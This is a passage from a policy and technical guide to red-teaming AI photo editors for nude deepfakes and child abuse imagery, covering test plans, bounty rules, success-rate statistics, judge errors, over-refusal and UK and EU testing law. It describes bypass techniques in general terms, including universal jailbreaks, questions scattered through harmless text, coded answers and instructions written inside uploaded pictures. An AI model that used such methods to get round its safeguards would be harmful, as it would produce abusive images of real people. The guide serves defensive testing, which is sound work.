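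Testers should not try to produce sexual images of children unless lawyers have confirmed that national law permits it. NIST mentions that a model's ability to make explicit videos of adults is partial evidence that it can make them of minors. That evidence concerns the model's capability and reveals very little about a filter that estimates age, so a provider can't use good results with adults to show that its child-protection safeguards work.

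### Choosing the testers

In-house staff can usually start testing soonest. They can read the logs, switch off one layer of safeguards at a time and work out why a request got through. But they know how the product is supposed to be used, and may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the filters. They are good at finding missing safeguards and faults in how layers connect, but less good at finding uses nobody in the company has imagined.

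Subject experts know how abuse happens, so they may notice that a harmless-looking sequence of edits resembles something offenders actually do. They may know little about how image models fail, though, and work best alongside someone who does. *Protect your AI model from misuse*, a guide from the child-protection charity Thorn, offers red teaming informed by "offender typologies", the recognisable kinds of people who commit this abuse. Thorn's service also includes plans to protect the staff involved, which any test of this material needs because looking at abusive pictures all day harms people, even when the pictures are synthetic.

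Outside contractors have experience getting past safeguards and are usually less loyal to the product. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, contractors hold no shares in the company and receive a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk they uncover. The developer drops those who do much worse than the others. These terms should keep contractors trying, but could also push them towards whatever earns the bonus most easily. A photo editor's provider could limit that by paying more for a new kind of bypass than for another example of a known one.

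Automated request generators can produce thousands of variations overnight and repeat them after every update. They are excellent for discovering that a filter depends on one word, but they may miss what a picture means to the person in it, and someone still has to check a sample of their results. Automation can also find universal jailbreaks, which are simple procedures that work for practically any blocked request. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produces them against the best-defended systems. The equivalent for a photo editor would be a procedure that works on practically any photograph. Building such an automated attack takes skill, but people without that skill may be able to use the jailbreaks it produces. A provider that relies only on human testers therefore leaves out a method that attackers can use.

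A public bounty pays outsiders for bypasses and brings in the widest range of people. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* makes a similar case for red-teaming competitions, in which participants develop new attacks. Both attract people providers wouldn't have thought to hire. But participants choose what to work on, and if payment depends on success, they have little reason to report failed attempts. A lack of reports might mean that the safeguards are strong or that the prize is too small.

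Bounty rules affect what the provider learns. According to Clymer and colleagues, participants in one Anthropic bounty did not know in advance what information they were trying to extract, and could submit answers without penalty. In the safety case, the hypothetical developer also buys bypasses on black markets once they become cheap enough for a novice. That may be defensible for weapons, but for nude images it would pay people who sell tools for abusing others, and monitoring the markets without buying is probably enough.

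NIST recommends a published policy on disclosing flaws and a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the policy. A bounty for finding flaws in an AI photo editor needs tighter rules than most, because without them the company would be paying participants to make fake nude images of anyone they chose. It should supply the photographs, forbid all others, exclude sexual requests about children, and state what proof to submit and when participants may publish. An invited group whose identities the provider has checked is safer than an open call, but less varied.

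### Testing the product that people use

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards. It recommends reporting on each major way a model is offered, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or subscription tiers. The same reasoning applies equally to image generation.

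For a photo editor, the team should test at least the website, the phone app and the programming interface, with both free and paid accounts. These should be ordinary accounts, since staff accounts may have relaxed limits. The team should type requests and also upload photographs, screenshots and pictures that contain writing. Some editors have tools that need no written instruction, so a text filter has nothing to check.

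The number of combinations grows quickly. Four ways into the product, six languages and two account types make 48 combinations, and trying 100 requests in each would take 4,800 attempts without repeating any. A small fixed set of requests can be run in every combination, and human testers can then concentrate on the combinations that look weak.

Account suspensions need separate treatment. If the provider keeps banning the red team, the testers spend their week opening accounts and learn little about the filters, but if it never bans them, the test leaves out a real obstacle. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers when the system would have banned them, and adding time to their recorded effort. A second team sets the amount by finding out how long a banned user would need to get back in. For a service that asks only for an email address, that may be a couple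 of minutes, so bans should add little to the recorded effort.

Testing the bare model is still a useful addition. NIST suggests comparing the model without safeguards, the model with them, and the finished product. If the bare model readily draws nudes and the product almost never shows one, the provider knows how much it depends on its filters and how serious it would be if one of them failed.

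### Recording enough to repeat a result

NIST asks for a description of each capability evaluation that is detailed enough to reproduce it, including the prompts and technical settings. Red-team results should be recorded in the same detail. For an edited photograph, the record should include the exact text, the uploaded file, the order of the steps, how the tester accessed the product, the account type, the language, the time, and the versions of the model and filters. It should also include failed attempts, because a record of only the successful picture doesn't show whether the request worked immediately or on the fortieth try.

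Somebody other than the original tester should repeat the test using only the record, to check whether prohibited material appears again. If that person has to ask what the tester did next, the record is incomplete. The record should also include who judged the picture and why they counted it as prohibited, especially in borderline cases such as a partly exposed buttock.

NIST would also have the team record the goal of the exercise, its members' expertise, and the time, resources and access they had. These details matter most when the team finds nothing, because they show how hard it searched.

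The finished test record is dangerous because it contains intimate pictures and working instructions for making more. The provider should encrypt it, limit who can open it and keep the pictures no longer than necessary. The provider can give managers and outside readers a shorter version without the pictures or instructions.

### Deciding when to test again

A passed test result applies only to the version tested and the dates of the test. Changes to the product, such as a new model, filter, language or editing tool, are reasons to repeat it. NIST also advises developers to consider another red-team exercise when they add safeguards in response to a risk, because the first results apply to the system without those safeguards.

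A product may need testing again even if it hasn't changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the discovery of new ways round safeguards as an example of an outside development that matters for the timing of tests. A misuse report or a suspicious pattern in the logs should also prompt a test. So should a popular forum thread describing a bypass, even if the method doesn't seem to work, because readers will start improving it.

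In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the red team continues after release and follows social media, black markets and new research as attackers would. The developer is meant to act before the estimated risk crosses its limit, and allows itself a month to notice and correct a problem, a figure the paper describes as an arbitrary placeholder. The provider of a hosted photo editor can probably respond faster, and has good reason to if a bypass can spread through a school in a day. It makes sense to run a short fixed set of tests after every small change and the full test after large ones, and to schedule a full test in case nothing else prompts one. The provider should write down these triggers before seeing any results, because another round of testing is inconvenient once a launch is near.

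### Whether to trust a provider's own test

*AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines AI red teaming as third-party evaluation, which would exclude in-house tests. Under NIST's broader definition, red teams would often work with the developers. The broader definition is more practical, because a provider that waited for outsiders would find its simplest mistakes too late. But outside testers are less likely to have a stake in the result, whereas employees may own shares, worry about delaying a launch or dislike embarrassing a colleague. If that leads them to stop looking even a little early, the result can be too favourable without anyone lying.

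In-house results deserve more trust when they show failures than when they show none, because a company has little reason to invent a bypass in its own product. This makes OpenAI's disclosure that some violating images got past both of its checks on Images 2.0 believable. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether the prompts, which OpenAI wrote, were difficult enough.

Independent testers can reduce bias because they choose their own requests and have no product launch to protect. They may still be wrong if they lack access to the system. For example, Yang and colleagues could not tell which safeguard had blocked their requests to the hosted version of Qwen. Testers in that position can miss weaknesses or overestimate a danger that another safeguard would have stopped. Giving them logs or a version with fewer safeguards makes their conclusions more reliable but carries some risk of leaks.

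A tester paid by the provider can still be independent in some respects, but the payment can create a conflict of interest. A contractor hoping for another contract may be reluctant to report problems. Thorn sells detection software as well as red teaming, so it could instead have an incentive to find problems that its products address. That bias is less worrying in a safety test, but a provider might want a second opinion before buying the software. A contract can help by setting a basic fee that doesn't depend on the result and letting the testers publish their methods and conclusions after a delay.

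Government testers are unlikely to fill the gap for photo editors. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes agreements that give its testing centre privileged access to models before and after release and let results be shared confidentially to improve safeguards. The centre has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it will focus on, but not sexual imagery.

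A small provider that can't afford a full outside test can run its own and have an independent reviewer check it. The UK institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess evidence that the developer has gathered. The reviewer could read the plan before the test, add some secret requests, and afterwards try to reproduce a random selection of the results. This wouldn't catch every problem, but it would make it much harder for the provider to mislead itself about how well its safeguards work.

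### A test plan for a photo-editing service

The plan below is for an imaginary company whose customers edit photographs by typing instructions or marking part of a picture. The company rents its image model from a larger developer and adds its own filters. The quantities are examples, and a service with more users or a history of abuse would need larger ones.

| Part of the plan | What the company will do |
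| --- | --- |
| Claim | Test whether an ordinary customer can use version 4.1 to turn a photograph of a clothed, identifiable adult into a realistic picture showing intimate parts or sexual activity. Freeze the model, filters and settings during the test. |
| Attackers | Finder: experienced, five days, €200, several accounts, public forums and other AI tools. Copier: no experience, one free account, 30 minutes. Neither alters the software or breaks into anything. |
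| Permissions | Get written agreement from the model's supplier, and promise testers that they will not face legal action or lose their accounts for following the plan. |
| Photographs | Use 12 paid adult models who have consented to these edits, and 40 computer-generated adults. Use no pictures of children and make no sexual requests about them. |
| Requests | Write 60 direct requests, 120 rewordings, 60 misuse patterns and 120 legitimate look-alikes. Hide a third of each group from the filter's developers. |
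| Testers | Two employees from outside the product team run the fixed set. An image-abuse specialist advises for three days, and four contractors act as finders. A generator produces variations. An invited bounty follows for four weeks. |
| Routes | Run a short set through the website, phone app and programming interface, with free and paid accounts, in six languages. Include uploads and the marking tool. Let the contractors choose where to dig deeper. |
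| Copying check | Give each successful method to a copier as a one-paragraph note, with photographs that the finder has not used. |
| Records | Save every attempt, including failures, with its inputs, route, time and versions. Note when the system would have suspended the account. Encrypt the pictures. |
| Stopping rules | If a picture seems to show a child or a person who has not consented, stop and call the named lawyer before doing anything else with the file. Any tester may stop at any time without giving a reason. |
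| Decision | The head of safety, whose bonus does not depend on sales, reads the results first. If a copier can repeat a bypass, restrict the affected tool until a correction passes its own test. An outside reviewer repeats 30 results chosen at random. |
| Next round | Run the short set after every change to the model, filters or tools. Run the full test every six months and before any major new feature. Start checking a credible new bypass within one working day. |

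## Measuring whether a safeguard holds

Red teams usually summarize their results with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced prohibited material. If a team makes 300 attempts to get a model to undress people in photographs and 9 succeed, the rate is 3%. That number means little unless the team also states which requests it sent, how many times it tried each one and how it decided that a picture counted as prohibited.

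The rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If nine pictures got through by chance from nine unrelated requests, a better filter can probably reduce such failures. But if all nine came from one rewording that worked on every photograph, the next person who uses that rewording will succeed nearly every time.

Before the EU ban took effect, the press reported bypass rates from just under 3% to 13% for leading image models. These figures probably come from *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 study by researchers at the company White Circle, although its lowest rate is slightly above 3%. The researchers obtained explicit female nudity with 13.33% of their prompts to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, 9.47% to Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.27% to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

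The researchers sent each prompt three times and counted it as a success if people confirmed explicit nudity in at least one of the pictures. GPT-Image-2's rate per picture was therefore between 1.1%, if each successful prompt worked only once, and 3.3%, if each worked all three times. An automated search had first used 2,500 image requests per product to look for promising approaches, and the rates above come from a further 1,500 requests that used the best five. So 13% is the rate a patient attacker with good software achieved, and it is a poor guide to an ordinary user's chance on a first try.

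### Trying more than once

Someone who badly wants a picture will try again after a refusal. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and no try affects any other. One try fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success in n tries is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the lowest and highest figures in the press range and to 0.52%, the share of hostile sexual prompts that led to an unsafe picture in OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.5.

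| Chance per try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries | Tries needed for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.52% | 5% | 41% | 133 |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | 23 |
| 13% | 75% | Over 99.9% | 5 |

A 3% rate may sound like decent protection, but on these assumptions a free afternoon is enough to defeat it.

The assumptions are often wrong, though. The generated picture varies by chance from one try to the next, but a filter that blocks a certain sentence will usually block the same sentence a minute later. In the extreme case, 3% of requests always work and the other 97% never do. A test that sends each request once will still give a success rate of 3%. But retrying doesn't help, so someone who picks one of these requests at random and sends it a hundred times has a 3% chance of success, not 95%.

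Most real systems are probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of all requests never work and the other half work 6% of the time, which again averages 3%. Ten tries at the same request then give a 23% chance, close to the formula's 26%, but a hundred tries give 50%, compared with the formula's 95%. When requests differ like this, the formula always overstates the effect of repetition, because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ rises more and more slowly as p grows. The easy requests therefore raise the average less than the hard ones lower it.

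Users can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn. In the White Circle study, the success rate on DALL·E 3 was 5.16% while the automated search was still running and 13.33% once it had settled on its best approaches. On GPT-Image-2, the rate rose from 1.52% to 3.27%. A person who reads each refusal and adjusts the request is doing the same thing more slowly. Account suspensions help the provider by cutting a run of attempts short.

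A team can find out how much repetition matters by sending each request more than once. Sending a hundred requests ten times each can distinguish the cases above, which sending a thousand different requests once each can't. If every request succeeds either ten times or never, chance plays no part, and the provider should look for what the successful requests have in common. If the successes are scattered across requests, the danger is that someone will keep trying until one works, and limits on repeated attempts will help. The success rates after one try and after ten are therefore both worth publishing, with the ten-try rate measured rather than calculated from the one-try rate.

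### When nothing gets through

A test with no successes doesn't show that the success rate is zero. It shows that the rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of tries. To find the limit, look for the value of p at which an empty result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 300 tries fail, the upper 95% bound on the success rate is about 1%, because if the true rate were above 1%, all 300 would fail less than 5% of the time.

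The imaginary photo-editing company in the test plan had 240 hostile requests. If it sends each one once and none gets past the safeguard, it can claim a bypass rate below about 1.25% for that mixture. For the 60 requests built on known misuse patterns, which matter most to a determined user, it can only claim a rate below 5%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it would need 3,000 tries without a bypass.

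Repeating requests adds less evidence than the number of tries suggests. If a team sends 30 requests ten times each, and each request either always works or never does, the 300 tries amount to only 30 observations and the bound is 10%.

When a few attempts succeed, the result also needs a range. On Images 2.0, 27 violating pictures out of roughly 3,100 got past both of OpenAI's checks, which gives a 95% range of about 0.6% to 1.3%. The 3.27% for GPT-Image-2 is based on about 16 successful prompts out of roughly 500, which gives a range of roughly 2% to 5%. The true uncertainty for GPT-Image-2 is probably larger, because the prompts came from only five approaches.

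### Errors by the judge

Somebody or something has to decide whether each picture is prohibited, and the choice of judge can change a result completely. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran an attack with a published success rate of 31.33% on DALL·E 3. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, counted a success for 17 of the 33 prompts. A stricter judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed written criteria, found 3 violating pictures in 990. (The unit changed too, from prompts to pictures. But three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so the judge accounts for most of the fall.)

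Two numbers describe how good a judge is. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking pictures that the judge flags. On DALL·E 3 pictures that people had labelled, NudeNet had a precision of 67% but a recall of 8%. InternVL2, a general-purpose vision model, had a precision of 35% and a recall of 79%. Gemini scored about 70% on both. These figures get worse when an attack program uses the judge for feedback, because the program learns to produce pictures that the judge wrongly flags.

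Poor recall is especially dangerous when a test finds nothing. If a judge with 8% recall flags none of 300 pictures, the rule of three's upper bound of 1% has to be divided by the recall, so the true rate could still be about 12%.

False alarms matter most when real violations are rare. Let r be the judge's recall and f the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flags. The rate it reports, m, is then

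m = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If the true success rate (p) is 1%, and the judge has a recall (r) of 90% and a false alarm rate (f) of 2% on harmless pictures, the measured rate (m) is 0.9% plus 1.98%, or about 2.9%. Nearly 70% of the apparent successes are mistakes. A team that knows r and f can calculate the true rate as p = (m − f) / (r − f), but it has to estimate r and f from hand-labelled pictures much like those in the test.

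The other remedy is for people to check everything the judge flags. In the White Circle study, this lowered the DALL·E 3 rate from 24.44% to 13.33%. Checking removes false alarms but doesn't find violations the judge missed, so the confirmed rates may be somewhat too low. The same applies to the study's results on hate, suicide and most of its other violent content, where the researchers multiplied the automated rate by the judge's precision.

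Human annotators also disagree. The study's annotators, who belonged to the research team, agreed moderately well about nudity, scoring 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For violence, hate, suicide and self-harm, agreement on DALL·E 3 pictures was only 0.24 to 0.38. The annotators counted explicit female nudity whether or not the woman was identifiable, but the EU ban on intimate material covers only identifiable people, so none of the study's percentages is a rate of infringement. A provider testing for the ban should base its criteria on the list of body parts in recital 12 and not change them once the test begins.

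### Hours of work, and how far a bypass reaches

For a well-protected system, the time it takes to find any bypass can be more informative than a percentage. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, in another released six months later. The experts still bypassed the newer model's safeguards, as they had with every system they had tested.

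The time needed to find a bypass is hard to average because some testers never find one. Suppose four people each have 40 hours, and one finds a bypass after ten hours and stops. One bypass per 130 hours of work is a better estimate of how hard the system is to break than "ten hours to the first bypass", which leaves out the 120 hours the others spent without success. Both figures are worth reporting. They also depend on the testers' skill, how honestly they log their time, and whether they have software to automate the tedious work.

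Since users copy each other's methods, the number of photographs a method works on matters at least as much as the time it took to find. An average success rate can hide a method that works on every photograph. Suppose a team tries 200 methods on 50 photographs each, and one method works on all 50 while the others never work. The attack success rate over the 10,000 attempts is 0.5%, yet anyone who knows the working method can make a nude image from any of the photographs. The report should therefore give the success rate of the best method alongside the average. Because the best of 200 methods usually ranks first partly by luck, its measured success rate will usually be too high, so the team should test it again on new photographs before quoting a figure.

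A bypass can also work on more than one product. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the security company Mindgard found that a simple prompt that had produced graphic sexual and violent images in ChatGPT also worked on Grok, although it never explicitly asked for such content. Other methods don't work across products. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 prompts that an earlier project had released for testing image services. An automated judge counted fewer than 1% as getting past DALL·E 3, and none worked on GPT-Image-2. A provider that hears of a bypass in a competitor's product should try it on its own, because there is no good way to guess whether it will work.

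### What a stricter filter costs

A filter that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a provider can improve its results just by making the filter refuse more requests. Every measurement of protection therefore needs a matching measurement of over-refusal, taken on the same version with the same settings.

The White Circle researchers varied the strictness of moderation in their own test system, which ran an open-weight image model behind OpenAI's moderation tool. An attack that succeeded 13% of the time under a permissive setting never succeeded under a very strict one, with no change to the image model. That improvement has to be weighed against the swimwear, breastfeeding and medical pictures that the strict setting would also block.

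Even when a filter refuses only a small share of legitimate requests, most of its refusals can be wrongful. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are legitimate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the 950 requests would have caused and how easily the other users can rephrase theirs. A provider should know what share of its refusals are wrongful before it treats every blocked user as a suspect.

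An average refusal rate over all traffic can also hide a filter's effect on small groups of legitimate users. Most requests to a photo editor are for routine changes, such as adjusting brightness, replacing a background or removing strangers. If one request in 1,000 involves a breastfeeding photograph and the filter refuses half of these, they add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. That rate can look very good even though the editor is close to useless for a midwife making a breastfeeding leaflet. Measuring refusal rates separately for each group of legitimate requests that resemble misuse reveals this problem.

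The fairest way to compare two filters is to adjust both until they refuse the same share of harmless requests, and then attack them. Anthropic's researchers did this with the safeguards described next, setting several of their filters to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public chatbot dataset.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Some of the largest published tests are of chatbot safeguards against questions about weapons. Though far from photo editing, they show what most of these measurements look like in practice. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described two filters, one that reads the user's request and one that reads the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of what is and isn't permitted.

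In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of this pair and found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. The researchers therefore built a filter that reads the question and answer together. To save computing power, they later put a lighter check in front of it, so that only suspicious conversations reach the filter. In the final system, the lighter check uses signals from inside the chatbot's own model and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

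Participants in a bounty programme looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. A language model graded each answer against what an unprotected model would give. A method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail of the unprotected model's answers, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

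| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filters for question and answer (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter second | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

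The final system has the lowest rate of discovery, and nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the 2025 design. Because the comparison rests on 13 discoveries against 1, a split at least this favourable to the newer system would occur about 15% of the time even if the two were equally robust per query. The queries also weren't independent. Testers sent 198,000 in 1,736 hours, nearly two a minute, so many must have been small variations on the same idea.

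Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table in 569,000 queries. A naive use of the rule of three would put the chance of one below 1 in 190,000 per query. Experts working outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The calculation was correct, but it applied only to the people and methods in the programme, and the outside experts used different methods.

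Much of the reported drop in refusals seems to come from something other than the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for the 2025 original, a sevenfold improvement, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. All these figures include any correct refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals can be no higher than they are and may be lower.

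Bypasses in these tests succeeded to different degrees, which a plain success rate doesn't show. Disguising a request can make the model's answers worse. In one check, a model that answered 74.2% of hard science questions correctly scored 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Garbled weapons advice may be harmless, but a slightly distorted nude with a recognisable face can hurt the person just as much as a perfect one, so a test of a photo editor shouldn't count poor picture quality as a success for the filter.

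### Image generators, and why the results don't form a league table

Published results for image tools range from below 1% to above 80%. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 reports 0.52%. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* reports success rates of up to 80.9% on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, using instructions drawn or written inside the uploaded picture. Its test set covers 15 categories of risk, and AI models judged the results.

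These figures come from three different kinds of test, so they don't show that Google's tools are far weaker than OpenAI's or that OpenAI has improved more than a hundredfold between versions. OpenAI sent a fixed set of hostile prompts and counted the unsafe pictures that the user would have seen. The visual study chose a route that text filters handle badly and covered many kinds of harm. The press range of roughly 3% to 13% comes from a test in which software tuned typed prompts to each product and people confirmed the nudity.

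The definition of a failure can by itself greatly change the failure rate. Yang and colleagues counted every edited picture Gemini returned for an openly harmful instruction as a failure, even if the picture was harmless. This gave a failure rate of 13.1%, about 25 times the 0.52% rate for Images 2.5. Counting failures the same way for Images 2.5 would raise its rate to 10.9% and close most of that gap. The prompts would still differ, so even this comparison doesn't show which product is safer.

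Some tests don't count attempts. The non-profit AI Forensics asked the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and run them in the browser, for a fake nude. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that seven of nine produced one from a basic request. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes the safeguards as lax. The resulting 78% is close to the visual study's figures, but it is a share of tools, not attempts, and a user of one of the seven may succeed every time. One plain request that succeeds is more informative than any of the percentages above for a person deciding whether these tools have working safeguards.

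Comparisons within a single study are much safer. In the search stage of the White Circle study, all four products faced the same kind of attack, and the confirmed rate was 40.1% for the image service Leonardo.ai and less than 6% for the products from Google and OpenAI. No plausible error by the judge would explain that difference. In the later stage, GPT-Image-2's rate of 3.27% is also clearly lower than Nano Banana 2's 9.47%. The gap between Nano Banana 2 and DALL·E 3 is small enough that it might be due to chance.

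Even then, the ranking holds only for the content tested. DALL·E 3 had the highest nudity rate of the three in the later stage, but its rate for images of self-injury was 0.9%, compared with 11.2% for GPT-Image-2 and 47.0% for Nano Banana 2. The researchers used a different model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts in the self-injury test, which makes the comparison less reliable. A buyer who chose a generator for a teenagers' app by its nudity score could end up with one that readily produces images of self-injury.

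### Whether one figure could be a legal pass mark

Adding a maximum failure rate to the EU regulation would be hard. A limit such as "below 1%" is meaningless until someone specifies the requests, the number of tries, the attacker's skill and who or what judges the responses. Providers will train their filters on any requests the authority publishes, which will improve the score more than the protection. But if the requests are secret, an honest provider can't check its product beforehand. Publishing examples and testing on a secret set of similar requests would help, as it does in school exams, but the authority would have to keep replacing the secret set as new bypasses appeared.

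Chance would also cause some products that meet the limit to fail. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a product passes only if 300 tries produce no prohibited picture. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass just 22% of the time. With 3,000 tries and up to 20 prohibited pictures allowed, it would pass about 92% of the time, while a system at exactly 1% would pass less than 5% of the time. The larger test solves the problem but costs ten times as much, and a small company might reasonably object to paying for it after every update.

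A success rate also doesn't reflect how many hostile requests a service receives, so an authority might want to require a lower rate from a larger service. A passing result could stop being valid overnight, because one universal jailbreak posted on a popular forum raises the success rate for everyone who reads it, even if the product hasn't changed.

A minimum standard for plain requests looks more workable, because the way people phrase them changes fairly slowly and an authority can easily reproduce a failure. The seven tools on Hugging Face would fail any sensible version of such a standard. But passing would show only that the provider had dealt with the easiest kind of misuse.

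Above that minimum, an authority would need several measurements. The success rate should come with its upper bound. This fits recital 12 better than the rate alone, because the recital calls for safeguards that "demonstrably" reduce the likelihood of prohibited output. A provider that has made 50 tries without a success has demonstrated only that the rate is probably below 6%. The authority would also want to know how well the best known bypass works, how long it took to find, and how many legitimate requests the filter blocks. Two providers could differ on all of these without either being clearly better, so comparing them would take judgement.

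The provider shouldn't make that judgement alone. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, written before lawmakers agreed on the ban, criticised the AI Act's earlier rules for letting each provider decide whether a risk was acceptable. Providers have the same discretion, less visibly, when they measure a safeguard, because a provider that chooses its own requests, unit and judge can nearly always find a flattering percentage. An authority can limit this by asking for the counts behind each rate, the criteria the judge applied and the attempts the team left out.

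## Legal limits on testing for illegal material

To measure an attack success rate, a tester has to try to obtain prohibited images. If those images are CSAM, obtaining them can be a crime. The factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (UK government, 2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing CSAM, including AI-generated images, is already illegal in the UK. A tester who obtains nine such images from 300 requests may therefore have committed nine offences in the course of getting a decent estimate of the failure rate.

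The UK government argued in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that without testing, developers cannot identify when their safeguards fail or check whether a repair works. The EU ban adds to this difficulty because a provider needs evidence that its measures reduce the likelihood of CSAM, and the most direct evidence may be illegal to obtain.

### Recital 13 and national criminal law

Recital 13 of the EU regulation only partly addresses this problem. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, the ban on CSAM systems should not prevent anyone from supplying or using a system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The recital's examples include authorities generating material to investigate crime and the "legitimate" use of a system in red teaming to assess whether it complies with the ban.

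The phrase "without right" comes from Directive 2011/93/EU, which requires member states to punish various acts involving CSAM when someone commits them without right. A directive binds governments, which then write their own criminal laws. One country might excuse scientific work and another only police work, so a tester has to find a defence in the law of the country concerned. Recital 13 does not provide a defence, because it explains a ban in the AI Act, and under recital 15 that ban does not preclude prosecution under criminal law.

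The recital may still help a tester in court. If a national defence is vague, such as one for "legitimate purposes", a lawyer can point out that EU lawmakers named red teaming as a legitimate use. The argument is much weaker where a statute lists who may handle CSAM and omits testers.

Recital 13 also refers to one purpose, assessing compliance with the ban. A provider testing its own editor before launch fits that description. Generating images to train a better filter fits less well, because the provider is correcting the system rather than assessing it. A provider may also need a defence in three countries if its testers are in Dublin, its contractors in Warsaw and its servers in Frankfurt.

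Neither recital 13 nor recital 15 creates a licence or a register of approved testers. A provider without clear national permission should therefore assume that it is not allowed to generate CSAM, even for good reasons.

### The UK's authorised testers

The UK has chosen to authorise particular people to carry out tests. Its Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to permit tests for CSAM, and the government tabled a broader version of that power on 12 November 2025. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version would also cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described the intended testers as technology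 firms and child-safety charities, which would examine models before release.

Parliament passed the bill as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026. The section lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, but it does not provide one itself. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, and the minister must then authorise the testers. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have made these regulations. If it has not, a company that generates CSAM in a test cannot yet rely on the defence.

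The regulations may set conditions and fees for an authorisation and create fines for breaches. The minister could also suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The minister promised "rigorous conditions" in a Lords debate on 27 November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for an expert group that would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers' wellbeing.

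Authorising testers in advance makes it harder for an offender to pose as one, because an official checks each applicant. But authorisation could be slow, and a small company might find the fees and conditions too burdensome. Section 111 also doesn't require anyone to test, so a company that would rather not know what its model can do can choose not to apply.

Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence may apply, and some of them could apply to a tester who never generates an image. One is possession of a "paedophile manual", which section 75 of the Act will extend to guidance on creating child abuse images. That might include a red team's log of successful prompts. Section 72 creates a new offence of making or adapting something for use in creating such images. A tester who fine-tunes an open-weight model to see how easily it starts producing them would seem to be doing this, although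 the UK government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. Neither section 72 nor section 75 was in force in late August 2026.

The list in section 112 contains no computer-misuse offence. Even an authorised tester will therefore want permission from whoever runs the system.

### The position in the United States

Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce CSAM. Arkansas and other states exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but a state exemption is no defence to a federal charge.

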